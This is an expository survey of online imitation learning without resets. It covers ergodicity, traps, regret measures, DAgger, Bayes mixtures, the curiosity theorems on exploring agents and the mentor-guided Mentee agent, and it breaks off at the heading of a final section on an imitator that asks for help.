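# Learning from a mentor in one unbroken history: imitation without resets or ergodicity

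## The problem of learning when nothing restarts

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns to act by copying the policy of a person or another program that already acts well. Papers call this person or program the demonstrator, expert, advisor or mentor, and "mentor" suits cases where the agent can ask for help while it works. In the neighbouring field of reinforcement learning, the agent receives numerical rewards and learns by trial and error which actions bring more of them.

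The mathematical theory of both fields mostly assumes that the agent can start again. A chess program can begin another game, and a robot in a simulator can return to its starting position. Many tasks don't allow this. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) contrasts a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash with one that has a single car. Its other example is a sales representative who emails potential clients and cannot restart a relationship with a real client. An accurate simulator would solve the problem, since the agent could make its mistakes there, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that any simulation could anticipate the diverse needs of clients.

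The driver with one car can make some errors that are permanent, and so cannot learn their consequences by making them and then doing better. The driver also cannot build up statistics about any one situation, because no situation repeats exactly.

### Policies, environments and histories

At each discrete time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns an observation oₜ, which may include a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history hₜ is the sequence of actions and observations before step t. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | h) to each possible next action a after a history h. An environment μ assigns a probability μ(o | h, a) to each possible next observation o after a history h and action a. Together, π and μ determine the probability of every history, which is the product π(a₁) · μ(o₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · μ(o₂ | h₂, a₂) · ….

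For the driver, the history contains every movement of the wheel and every camera image since the first day. The environment may respond to any part of this history. For example, a tyre that scraped a kerb in March can burst in June. An environment that can respond in this way is called a general environment. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, work in this setting and refer only to observations, not states.

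Most of reinforcement learning uses a narrower model, the finite Markov decision process (MDP). In a finite MDP, each observation is one of finitely many states, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the notation above, μ(s′ | h, a) = p(s′ | s, a) for every history h that ends in state s. A crude MDP for the driver might have the states "on the road", "in the garage" and "wrecked".

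Cohen and colleagues point out that any general environment becomes an MDP if the whole history counts as the state. The Markov property then holds trivially. But the history grows at every step, so the agent never visits the same state twice. It therefore loses the practical advantage of a finite MDP, where it can try the same state again and count what happens.

### Conditions that rule out permanent mistakes

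An environment is episodic if it restarts after a fixed number of steps T, each time from the same state or from a state drawn anew from the same starting distribution. An agent that crashes in such an environment loses at most the rest of one episode.

Without restarts, theorists usually assume ergodicity instead. Ryabko and Hutter call an MDP ergodic if the agent can get back to every state whatever it has done so far. Textbooks call nearly the same condition communicating, meaning that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second with positive probability. The strict definition of "ergodic", given in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), is stronger. It requires every stationary policy (one that depends only on the present state) to produce a chain of states that is irreducible, meaning that it keeps returning to every state, and aperiodic,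 meaning that it does not run in a fixed cycle. A driver who can always refuel and go home has a communicating environment, but it is not strictly ergodic, because the policy of staying in the garage keeps the car there. From here on, "ergodic" has the looser sense, which is the one that matters for permanent mistakes.

Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, describe two classes of MDP broader than the ergodic class. A weakly communicating MDP has one set of mutually reachable states that the agent never leaves, plus perhaps some transient states that it leaves for good whatever it does, such as the first hundred miles of a new engine. Mistakes in such an MDP still can't do lasting harm. Multichain MDPs are the most general class. In these, a single policy may settle into different closed regions, some worse than others, with no path back. Yu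 and Heidt give the example of a robot that descends a steep slope and cannot climb up again. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) places ergodic MDPs within the weakly communicating class, and that class within the multichain one. A multichain MDP may therefore contain a trap, a situation from which good outcomes are permanently out of reach, but it need not.

Yu and Heidt have algorithms that converge to optimal policies in multichain MDPs. The algorithms start from the transition graph, which shows which states are reachable from which. Yu and Heidt also remark that several trajectories may be necessary, because one may not cover all the relevant states. The driver with one car has only one trajectory and doesn't have the graph.

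A chain of states mixes when the influence of its starting point fades, and it mixes rapidly when that influence fades exponentially fast. For example, if a mentor takes the wheel after a wrong turn and gets back to the usual roads within minutes, the wrong turn soon stops mattering.

Ryabko and Hutter showed that a learner can succeed under a weaker condition than ergodicity. It must be able to regain the level of reward, but it can do so by a new route. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, the best long-run average reward (strictly, its upper limit) is still attainable. Value-stability is a stronger property. In a value-stable environment, a learner that blunders for k steps before learning the truth about the environment can catch up with one that acted optimally all along, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k. Ryabko and Hutter proved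 that for any countable class of value-stable environments, there is a single policy that attains the best possible average reward in every one of them.

So learning in a single history is possible in principle, provided that the learner can recover from its mistakes. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) consider ergodicity unrealistic for the real world, and point out that readers can never go back to the state they were in before reading the sentence. That rules out literal returns to a state, but it doesn't rule out Ryabko and Hutter's weaker conditions, which fail only where some loss is permanent, such as a wrecked car or a lost client.

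### Heaven or Hell

Suppose that on the first morning the driver comes to a fork and doesn't know where either road leads. One leads to a city with steady work and a reward of 1 every day from then on. The other leads over a rotten bridge, after which every reward is 0. Marcus Hutter gave the abstract version in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and two possible environments, μ₀ and μ₁. In μ₀, taking action 0 first leads to reward 1 forever, and taking action 1 first leads to reward 0 forever. In μ₁, the rewards are reversed. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

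No unaided learner can have a guarantee here. Suppose the learner chooses action 1 with probability p. Over T steps its expected reward is pT in μ₁ and (1 − p)T in μ₀. The best policy earns T in either environment, so the learner falls short by (1 − p)T in μ₁ and pT in μ₀. These shortfalls add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more, and no learner does better in the worst case than one that tosses a fair coin. More experience does not help, because when the learner knows for certain which environment it is in, after the first reward, no remaining action makes any difference.

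The set of possible environments creates this obstacle for any learning algorithm. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* makes the general point that, for some classes of environments, no policy's average reward approaches the optimum in every member. Such a policy does exist for the class of ergodic MDPs. A Bayesian learner that gives probability one half to each of μ₀ and μ₁ expects T/2 from either road, so it has no reason to prefer one.

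Plaut and colleagues classify approaches to the problem by their assumptions. Most work assumes that every error is recoverable, whether through restarts, a communicating MDP or a lenient definition of regret. A smaller body of work gives the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid catastrophe. The remaining approach relies on outside help. If a mentor knows about the bridge, a single query (a step at which the agent asks the mentor to choose or show the action) is enough, provided the agent asks before it turns the wheel. If the mentor would also have guessed, an agent that copies the mentor still does as well as the mentor, but the expected reward is only T/2. With a mentor's help, success is measured against the mentor's policy rather than the best possible one.

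### Two ways to measure regret

Regret is the usual measure of how far a learner falls short of a reference policy, here the mentor's. In an environment with traps, two definitions of regret give very different results.

Regret against the mentor's own run is the expected total reward the mentor would have collected by acting from the start, minus the agent's expected total reward. Regret from the current history compares the two at each step, starting from the history the agent has actually produced. The gap at each step is how much more reward the mentor would collect from that point than the agent will over some stretch of the future, and the regret is the sum of these gaps over time.

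In the driver example, the main road gives a reward of 1 a day. A shortcut over the rotten bridge destroys the car on first use, so the reward is 0 that day and every day after. The mentor always takes the main road. The agent does the same for ten days, then tries the shortcut on day 11.

| | 1,000 days | 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor's total reward | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Agent's total reward | 10 | 10 |
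| Regret against the mentor's own run | 990 | 9,990 |
| Regret from the current history, looking one day ahead | 1 | 1 |
| Regret from the current history, looking ten days ahead | 55 | 55 |

With a one-day view, the only gap is on day 11, when the mentor would have earned 1 and the agent earns 0. With a ten-day view, the gaps start on day 2, when the crash first falls within the window, and rise from 1 to 10 by day 11, for a total of 55. From day 12 on, every gap is zero because the mentor could not earn anything with a wrecked car either.

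Theorists look for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average regret per step goes to zero. When regret is measured against the mentor's own run, a sublinear bound rules out the early crash, except with a probability that shrinks as the horizon grows. But an agent can crash every time and still meet a sublinear bound on regret measured from its current history. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, accept the same consequence for their own criterion, which counts an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" as optimal from then on.

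There is still a serious case for the lenient definition. Elelimy and colleagues propose deviation regret, a measure of this family, because a high average reward may only show that the agent happened to land in a favourable region, and nobody can rerun the history to find out. They would instead judge an agent by how it handles the situations it finds itself in. This is a reasonable way to assess whether an agent keeps adapting, but the wrecked driver shows why it is too weak for assessing whether it is safe to let the agent act at all.

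The choice of definition matters much less in environments where errors can be repaired quickly. If a mentor could repair any single error within a few days, each error loses the learner a few days' reward under either definition.

### What restarts give imitation learning

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, uses ordinary supervised learning to train a classifier that predicts the mentor's action from the state, using recorded examples. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how small errors compound. Suppose the classifier disagrees with the mentor with probability ε on the states the mentor visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the learner sees the states the mentor would have seen, so the chance of a first mistake somewhere in T steps is at most Tε. After that mistake, it may reach states for which it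 has no examples and go wrong on all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T²ε. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this bound is 10, out of a worst possible 100.

This argument relies on fresh episodes in two ways. The rate ε is an average over many independent runs of the mentor from the same starting distribution, and the end of the episode caps the damage from a mistake at T. For the driver with one car, T is a whole working life. Once T exceeds 1/ε, which is 1,000 steps in the example, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the worst possible cost.

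The classical remedy was to train the learner on the states it produces itself. In Ross and Bagnell's forward training, the learner has a separate policy for each of the T steps of an episode. To train the policy for step t, the learner runs the policies already trained for steps 1 to t − 1, and the mentor chooses an action in the resulting state. The new policy is fitted to many such choices. Each policy therefore encounters the same distribution of states in use as in training, but training each one requires repeatedly restarting the episode from step 1.

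Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, replaced the T policies with a single one. In each round, their algorithm, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), runs the current policy for T steps, sometimes with the mentor in control, and records what the mentor would do in each state. It then adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection. The analysis treats the rounds as steps of online learning, where a learner is "no-regret" if its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. (This regret counts disagreement with the mentor, and is separate from the two regrets in reward above.) After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one policy in the sequence imitates the mentor on the states it produces itself nearly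 as well as that best policy does on the states met in training. The argument uses restarts because the loss in each round is an average over T-step runs from the start.

Ross and colleagues show that a learner with a small imitation loss ε incurs an extra cost of at most uTε over an episode of T steps, where u is the greatest extra cost of one wrong action if the mentor takes over immediately afterwards. They consider runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the mentor finishes the episode. Moving the handover one step later adds, on average, at most u times the probability that the two disagree at that step, and T such moves turn the mentor's run into the learner's. If the mentor recovers quickly, as in a rapidly mixing environment, u is a constant and the bound grows only as Tε. If the wrong action destroys the car, u is of order T and the bound is again of order T²ε, so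 the linear result requires recoverable mistakes as well as restarts.

An experiment with DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart shows how imitation learning can depend on resets. The track floats in space, and a kart that falls off reappears in the middle of the track. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of training, with one lap per round, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off. It had learned from near-disasters in the earlier rounds, when the game put the kart back on the track after each fall.

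In 2024 Dylan Foster and colleagues revised the standard view, held for more than a decade, that interaction with the mentor prevents errors from compounding. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates their result. The learner receives n complete demonstrations and chooses, from a finite class Π that contains the mentor's policy, the policy that gives these demonstrations the highest probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the mentor's distributions over whole episodes is at most a constant times log(|Π|/δ)/n. This squared distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the mentor is deterministic, the learner's shortfall in reward is at most a constant times the squared distance times R, the largest total reward possible in one episode.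 Neither bound contains the episode length T, so the guarantee is "horizon-free" as long as R does not grow with T.

The bound depends on restarts through n, the number of demonstrations. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.01, log(|Π|/δ) is about 18.4. Ignoring constants, 2,000 demonstrations give a bound of about 0.009. A single unbroken history is only one demonstration, so the bound is about 18.4, which is uninformative because the bounded quantity cannot exceed 1.

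Although cloning is already this good, interaction often helps in practice. Two papers from 2026 attribute this to conditions that Foster's analysis leaves out. Sriraman and colleagues study a noisy mentor, who follows a good policy but at each step, with probability η, takes an action from some other source. Once η is high enough to cause more than about one error per episode, the number of recorded demonstrations a learner needs to match the clean policy grows exponentially with episode length. This is probably because so few long demonstrations are free of corruption. At η = 0.2 and 31 steps, only about one in a thousand is. If the learner can instead obtain the noisy mentor's choices along its own runs, the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially.

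In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study learners too simple to represent the mentor's policy. Such a learner may still be able to represent the mentor's value function, which gives the expected reward for each action if the mentor acts from then on. They proved that this is enough with interaction. Without interaction or further assumptions, the amount of data needed must grow with the number of states or with the complexity of the class of possible mentor policies. Their algorithm outperformed both cloning and DAgger on simulated control tasks, most clearly when the learner's neural network was much smaller than the mentor's.

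Both analyses are episodic. Viano and colleagues train one step of the episode at a time, as in forward training, and Sriraman and colleagues begin a new run in every round. Restarts are easy in the application both groups have in mind, training one language model on another's output, where an episode can be a single answer to a prompt. In all this work the mentor's advice may come after the learner has acted, because a bad run spoils only one episode, whereas the driver with one car needs the advice beforehand.

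### Learning from a single sequence

The Bayes mixture is a statistical tool whose guarantees hold along one sequence that never repeats. The learner starts with a finite or countable list of models of the mentor, each a complete policy, and gives each model π a prior weight w(π), with the weights adding up to 1. After each of the mentor's actions, it multiplies every model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. These are the posterior weights, and the mixture's prediction is the average of the models' predictions under them. Cohen and colleagues use a version that counts only the mentor's actions as evidence, since the agent's own actions carry no information about the mentor.

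Suppose the driver has two models of how the mentor behaves at a narrow bridge when another car approaches. The mentor waits with probability 0.9 in model A and 0.5 in model B. Each model has prior weight 0.5.

| Mentor's actions so far | Weight of A | Weight of B | Mixture's probability of "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| wait, wait, wait | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| wait, wait, wait, go | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.72 |

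Three waits have probability 0.729 under A and 0.125 under B, so A gets most of the weight. One "go" then makes the two weights nearly equal again. The learner can never rule out either model, because the mentor acts with some randomness and both models allow whatever it does. The learner can only shift its confidence between them.

The guarantee holds because the mixture's probability for any sequence of the mentor's actions is a weighted sum of the models' probabilities, so it is at least w(π) times the probability that any one model π assigns. Total prediction loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actions that occurred, so the mixture's loss exceeds that of π by at most ln(1/w(π)). With two equally weighted models, this bound is ln 2, or about 0.69, however long the history. In the table, A gave the four actions a probability of 0.0729 and the mixture gave them 0.0677,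 so the mixture's excess loss was 0.07.

The expected excess at a single step is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over actions, it is the sum, over all actions a, of P(a) · ln(P(a)/Q(a)). It is zero when P and Q agree and large when P gives weight to something that Q treats as very unlikely. If the mentor acts at every step, the expected KL divergences from the mentor's true distribution to the mixture's sum to at most ln(1/w) over the whole history, where w is the prior weight of the true mentor model. This total is finite even over infinitely many steps, so the mixture's average error goes to zero. The derivation does not assume episodes or require any state to occur twice. The environment can be arbitrarily general because the learner is predicting the mentor and does not need to model the environment.

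The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose that an imitator drives into the river with probability 0.001 at some step and the mentor never does. The divergence from mentor to imitator is about 0.001, which looks harmless, but the divergence from imitator to mentor is infinite. The second matters more for safety, and the inequality above bounds only the first. It also doesn't cover the steps at which the agent acts alone, because the agent gets no new evidence about the mentor there.

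The inequality's one assumption about the mentor is realizability, which means that the true mentor policy is among the models and has a weight above zero. Suppose the mentor in fact waits at the bridge 70 per cent of the time. The KL divergence from this behaviour is about 0.15 to model A and about 0.08 to model B, so in the long run the weight moves to B. After 200 crossings the odds in favour of B are typically above a million to one, and a learner that acts on them will wait half the time, with high confidence.

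A larger class of models is more likely to contain the true one. One class that Cohen and colleagues suggest is all policies that a program can compute in linear time, with prior weights that halve for each additional bit of program length. But a larger class leaves a smaller weight for each model. For a mentor whose shortest program has 1,000 bits, ln(1/w) is roughly 693, a thousand times its value in the two-model example.

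## Why unaided exploration ends badly

An agent without a mentor can learn what its actions do only by taking them. The usual standard for such an agent is to act as well as possible, in the long run, in whatever environment it faces. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that, under one assumption, an agent that meets this standard in every computable environment will either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. A Bayesian agent can avoid this result by exploring less, but it may then keep a poor policy forever. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a mentor.

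### Asymptotic optimality

The value of a policy π after a history hₜ is the expected sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π, hₜ) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …]

The discount weights γₜ are often powers of a constant such as 0.99, and Γₜ is the sum of the weights from step t on. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 means the highest possible reward at every step from then on. V*(hₜ) is the highest value that any policy could have from the same history.

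Lattimore and Hutter defined two standards. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap V*(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) goes to zero in every environment of a given class (with probability 1, where chance plays a part). It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gaps over the first t steps goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

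Both standards judge the agent from its current history, so the driver who has wrecked the only car counts as optimal, as under the lenient kind of regret. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent can even achieve weak asymptotic optimality by steering into a trap where the best policy is simple. Aslanides (2017) gives this in *AIXIjs* as a reason to take asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt" in environments with traps.

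Even so, Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong standard in all computable environments. Suppose that "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each one lowers its value. If the policy is deterministic, it makes no more of these runs after some fixed step. Now suppose the environment is the same except that, after that step, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1. The policy behaves exactly as before and never finds the reward.

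A randomised policy can avoid this problem by exploring with a probability that shrinks to zero slowly enough that exploration never stops, such as 1/t at step t. But that schedule still fails in some environments. If an effect is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent will explore at just one of those steps, on average, in its whole life. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent called Inq that solves this by making its probability of exploring depend on how much it expects to learn. Inq was the first agent proved to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those with randomness. The proof requires that the agent doesn't become more and more farsighted as it ages.

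### The curiosity theorems

Suppose the driver's main road gives a reward of 0.8 a day. A shortcut over a rotten bridge gives 0.5, and the bridge has a 1 in 100 chance of collapsing at each crossing. A strongly asymptotically optimal driver will keep taking the shortcut until the bridge collapses, even though a driver who knew all this would never take it.

To see why, suppose that the driver crosses the bridge 20 times and then never again, although the fork comes up every day. A second environment is identical until the 21st crossing, after which every reward is 1. A computer could simulate it, so it belongs to the class in which the driver must do well. The driver has the same experiences in both environments, and so never makes the 21st crossing in the second one either. The driver's value there is then at most 0.8 each morning at the fork, when it could be 1. This gap never closes, which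 contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of crossings.

Cohen and colleagues call the general result the "Try Everything" lemma. If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, then with probability 1 the agent carries out every computable plan of every finite length in that situation infinitely often. A car that survives each crossing with probability 0.99 has a 0.37 probability of surviving 100 crossings, a 0.007 probability of surviving 500, and zero probability of surviving infinitely many.

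The theorem, which follows from the lemma, states that for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. Its one condition, the No Heaven assumption, is that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't approach 1. An event is accessible infinitely often if some computable plan, begun in a situation that recurs forever, brings it about within a fixed number of steps with at least a fixed probability ε > 0. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible.

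The paper's title comes from applying this to the event "the agent gets destroyed". If that event becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. They grant that the word would be wrong for a chess program, which cannot destroy itself but lacks nothing as a result. But a person or an autopilot with no way to destroy itself has lost a great deal of ordinary capacity. They note that mental hospitals treat even a pen as giving people the power to destroy themselves.

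"Incapacitated" is an interpretation, however, and the formal definition also covers harmless cases. If the roads grow safer every year, so that the chance of a fatal crash eventually falls below any fixed ε, destruction becomes inaccessible in the technical sense even though the driver can still go anywhere. An agent in such a world could therefore satisfy the theorem without coming to harm.

The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because it requires the dangerous opportunity to come up in a positive fraction of all steps. A fork that the driver meets every day qualifies, but one that appears only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does not.

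Neither theorem gives a time by which the event will happen, and the delay can be enormous. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves that the gap between its agent's value and the best possible value eventually stays below any tolerance chosen in advance. At every step, the agent picks a random action with a small constant probability. If that probability is 0.01 and there are ten actions, the agent picks each action with probability at least 0.001, so in a recurring situation it will eventually carry out every finite plan. But a particular three-step plan might come up by chance only once in a billion opportunities, and a car would wear out before then.

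### How much the theorems assume

The No Heaven assumption fails if the main road gives a reward of 1 every day, as it did in the earlier example of the wrecked car. A driver who knows that 1 is the maximum has no better reward to look for. The assumption also fails in the Heaven or Hell problem, where one road leads to the maximum reward forever. But it is easy to satisfy with a reward scale whose maximum no policy can sustain. Rewards of 1 can still occur infinitely often, as long as they don't fill nearly all of the period the agent cares about.

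Designers could deliberately break the assumption by giving the agent almost the maximum reward forever and making sure it recognises this. Cohen and colleagues think this would basically amount to freezing the agent's policy. It also wouldn't help the existing asymptotically optimal agents, which include Inq and two weakly optimal agents. One of these two, a Thompson sampling agent, repeatedly draws an environment at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. The other, BayesExp, explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough. All three agents try everything, whether or not they could get near-maximal reward forever.

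The size of the class of environments is more open to dispute. The proof requires the agent to do well even in a world where the 21st crossing of a rotten bridge brings endless reward, a possibility no sensible driver takes seriously. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that rules out such worlds from the start, or to one that explores only where it is confident it can return, as some of the safe-exploration methods that Cohen and colleagues review do. Either kind of agent gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy in every computable environment, and relies on having ruled out the right worlds. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether people could fly if they jumped from high enough. The child never tried it, but was bothered that the question would stay open and that not knowing might mean a huge loss.

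The theorems therefore do not settle whether an agent can explore a little and survive. They show that a particular guarantee is incompatible with lasting safety, even though it is much weaker than sublinear regret against the best policy's own run.

### Bayesian agents that stop exploring

The Bayes mixture described earlier predicts a mentor, but an agent can use the same method to predict its environment. The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. Its mixture covers every computable environment, and it always follows the policy with the highest expected value under that mixture, which makes it Bayes-optimal. It explores only when it expects the information to gain it more reward than it gives up by exploring.

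Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau (2010) disproved this in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors* and extended the result to any fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter explain that the key idea was that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

An example from Cohen and colleagues can be restated with roads. The main road gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. A new road gives 0 until it opens and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the new road never opening and 1/4 to its already being open, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later opening dates. Its discount factor is 0.9. The agent explores because trying the new road at once has an expected value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

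Suppose the agent also tries the new road at step 100 and finds it closed. The probability that the road will ever open is now 1/103. Another attempt has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent stays on the main road and gets no more evidence about the new one. If the new road opens at step 101, the agent misses half the available reward at every step from then on. Given the curiosity theorems, Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable for an agent to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

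A bad prior can prevent exploration altogether. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior for any computable policy π, such as staying in the garage. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ, an ordinary mixture of all computable environments, until the agent deviates from π. After that, every reward in ν is 0. The remaining weight goes to ξ itself, which gets ε for every 1 given to ν. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. If the agent deviates, it expects a reward of 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its overall expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.09 when ε = 0.1. The agent therefore never leaves the garage as long as its expected reward for staying there under ξ is more than 0.1.

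In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic agent can keep getting only a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get half. Some conditions prevent this problem. AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward, because threats about the future then don't affect it. In ergodic MDPs, a Bayes-optimal agent that becomes steadily more farsighted is strongly asymptotically optimal, but no mistake is permanent in those environments.

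Leike and Hutter call their own priors unnatural, and a sensible prior may well do better, but a Bayes-optimal agent's behavior in a dangerous place still depends on its prior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) notes that the prior may keep AIXI out of traps or lead it into them. Extra exploration reduces this dependence, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as one way to explore more. However, Thompson sampling is also one of the methods that try everything. Leike and Hutter similarly object that BayesExp has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

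### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to childhood. Parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. By adulthood, the child should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

Mentee is a Bayes-optimal agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor. It keeps one Bayes mixture over all computable environments and another over possible mentor policies, and updates the second only on the mentor's actions. At each step it defers to the mentor with probability β(hₜ). Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected value under its current beliefs. The mentor can be a person or an existing program and doesn't have to be an expert, but the designers must trust it not to cause the harm they fear.

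The mentor does not need to recognise danger either. Other methods rely on a supervisor who blocks harmful actions, and Cohen and colleagues consider this better where it works, because it interferes less with the agent. But a person may avoid a complicated and disastrous sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and fail to see the danger when a machine begins it.

The probability of deferring depends on information gain, which is the KL divergence from Mentee's beliefs after some experience to its beliefs beforehand. For example, suppose the driver wants to know how often a side street has a free parking space, and at first considers every frequency equally likely. The expected gain from the first visit is 0.19, using natural logarithms. After ten visits, half of them successful, the expected gain from the next visit is 0.04, and after a hundred it is 0.005.

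Let G(m, k) be the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor's control. Then

β(hₜ) = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · G(m, k)}

where m runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on, k runs from 0 to m − 1 (or to t, if that is smaller), and η is a constant that sets how readily Mentee defers. The fractions add up to 1, so β is never more than 1. Half of the total belongs to spells of one step, a sixth to spells of two steps and a twelfth to spells of three. Mentee decides afresh at every step whether to defer, so a long spell of mentoring requires many separate decisions to go the same way. The terms with k above 0 count spells that began earlier, which gives Mentee some chance of completing them.

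β goes to zero with probability 1. The proof assumes that both priors have finite entropy, so Mentee starts with only a finite amount to learn. If the probability of deferring for the sake of an m-step spell kept returning to some ε > 0, the mentor would each time have at least an εᵐ chance of controlling the whole spell. Mentee would then gain infinite information over its life, which is impossible.

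The main guarantee is that, in the limit, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's, with probability 1. As the information left in the mentor's behaviour runs out, Mentee's predictions of what would happen under the mentor's policy become accurate. Its predictions about its own policy also become accurate, because it constantly observes the results. Since it always chooses the policy it expects to be best, it could fall short of the mentor by some fixed amount infinitely often only if one of these predictions kept being wrong. Mentee may also exceed the mentor, which can't be expected of an agent that only imitates. The proof requires finite entropy, realizability for both the mentor and the environment, and a limit on how farsighted the agent becomes.

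The guarantee has no convergence rate, so it doesn't bound how many times Mentee will need the mentor or how long Mentee will take to catch up. Ebtekar and Cohen's later agent does have a rate. Mentee's guarantee also measures value from the current history, so it holds even if Mentee wrecks the car.

Such an accident is possible because only Mentee's exploration is safe. Whenever Mentee doesn't defer, it acts on beliefs that may be wrong, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that poor generalisation could then lead it to destruction. Mentee could act alone on its first day, when its beliefs are little more than its prior. In the Heaven or Hell problem, it could take either road and still satisfy the theorem.

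### The grid-world experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid, using the AIXIjs software. Some cells held walls, and some held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start. Each cell had a 0.2 chance of being a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

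The comparison agents were Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor acting alone. At the start, each learning agent assigned equal probability to a cell being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Exact planning required too much computation, so the agents looked six steps ahead and estimated the value of actions from 1,200 sampled futures. Mentee's possible mentors were all the policies that, in each cell, choose at random among some fixed set of directions. There are 15¹⁰⁰ of these, but Mentee could treat each cell separately.

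Over 20 runs, Mentee earned a higher average reward than every other agent, including its mentor. The asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on 6.7 ± 2.5 per cent of its steps, and its probability of deferring fell slowly. It also lost some reward because the mentor kept leading it away from the dispensers and its approximate planner was slow to bring it back. Other random seeds gave similar results.

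This test was small, and it favoured Mentee because the mentor knew every trap and Mentee's models included the true one. Mentee probably did well because its prior gave each unvisited cell a one-in-four chance of being a trap, so when acting alone it had good reason to keep to cells the mentor had already crossed. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior and no mentor would probably have stayed near the start and earned almost nothing, but the experiment did not include such an agent.

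## An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Mentee leaves its exploration to a mentor but can still wreck the car on its first day. The agent in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* has no rewards and no model of its environment. It tries only to act as the mentor would, and it asks the mentor when its best models of the mentor disagree. Cohen and colleagues proved finite bounds for this agent that cover its whole life, including the first day. They present these as the first formal results for imitation in an environment that doesn't reset. Earlier theory for agents in general environments described only their behaviour in the limit.

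### The algorithm

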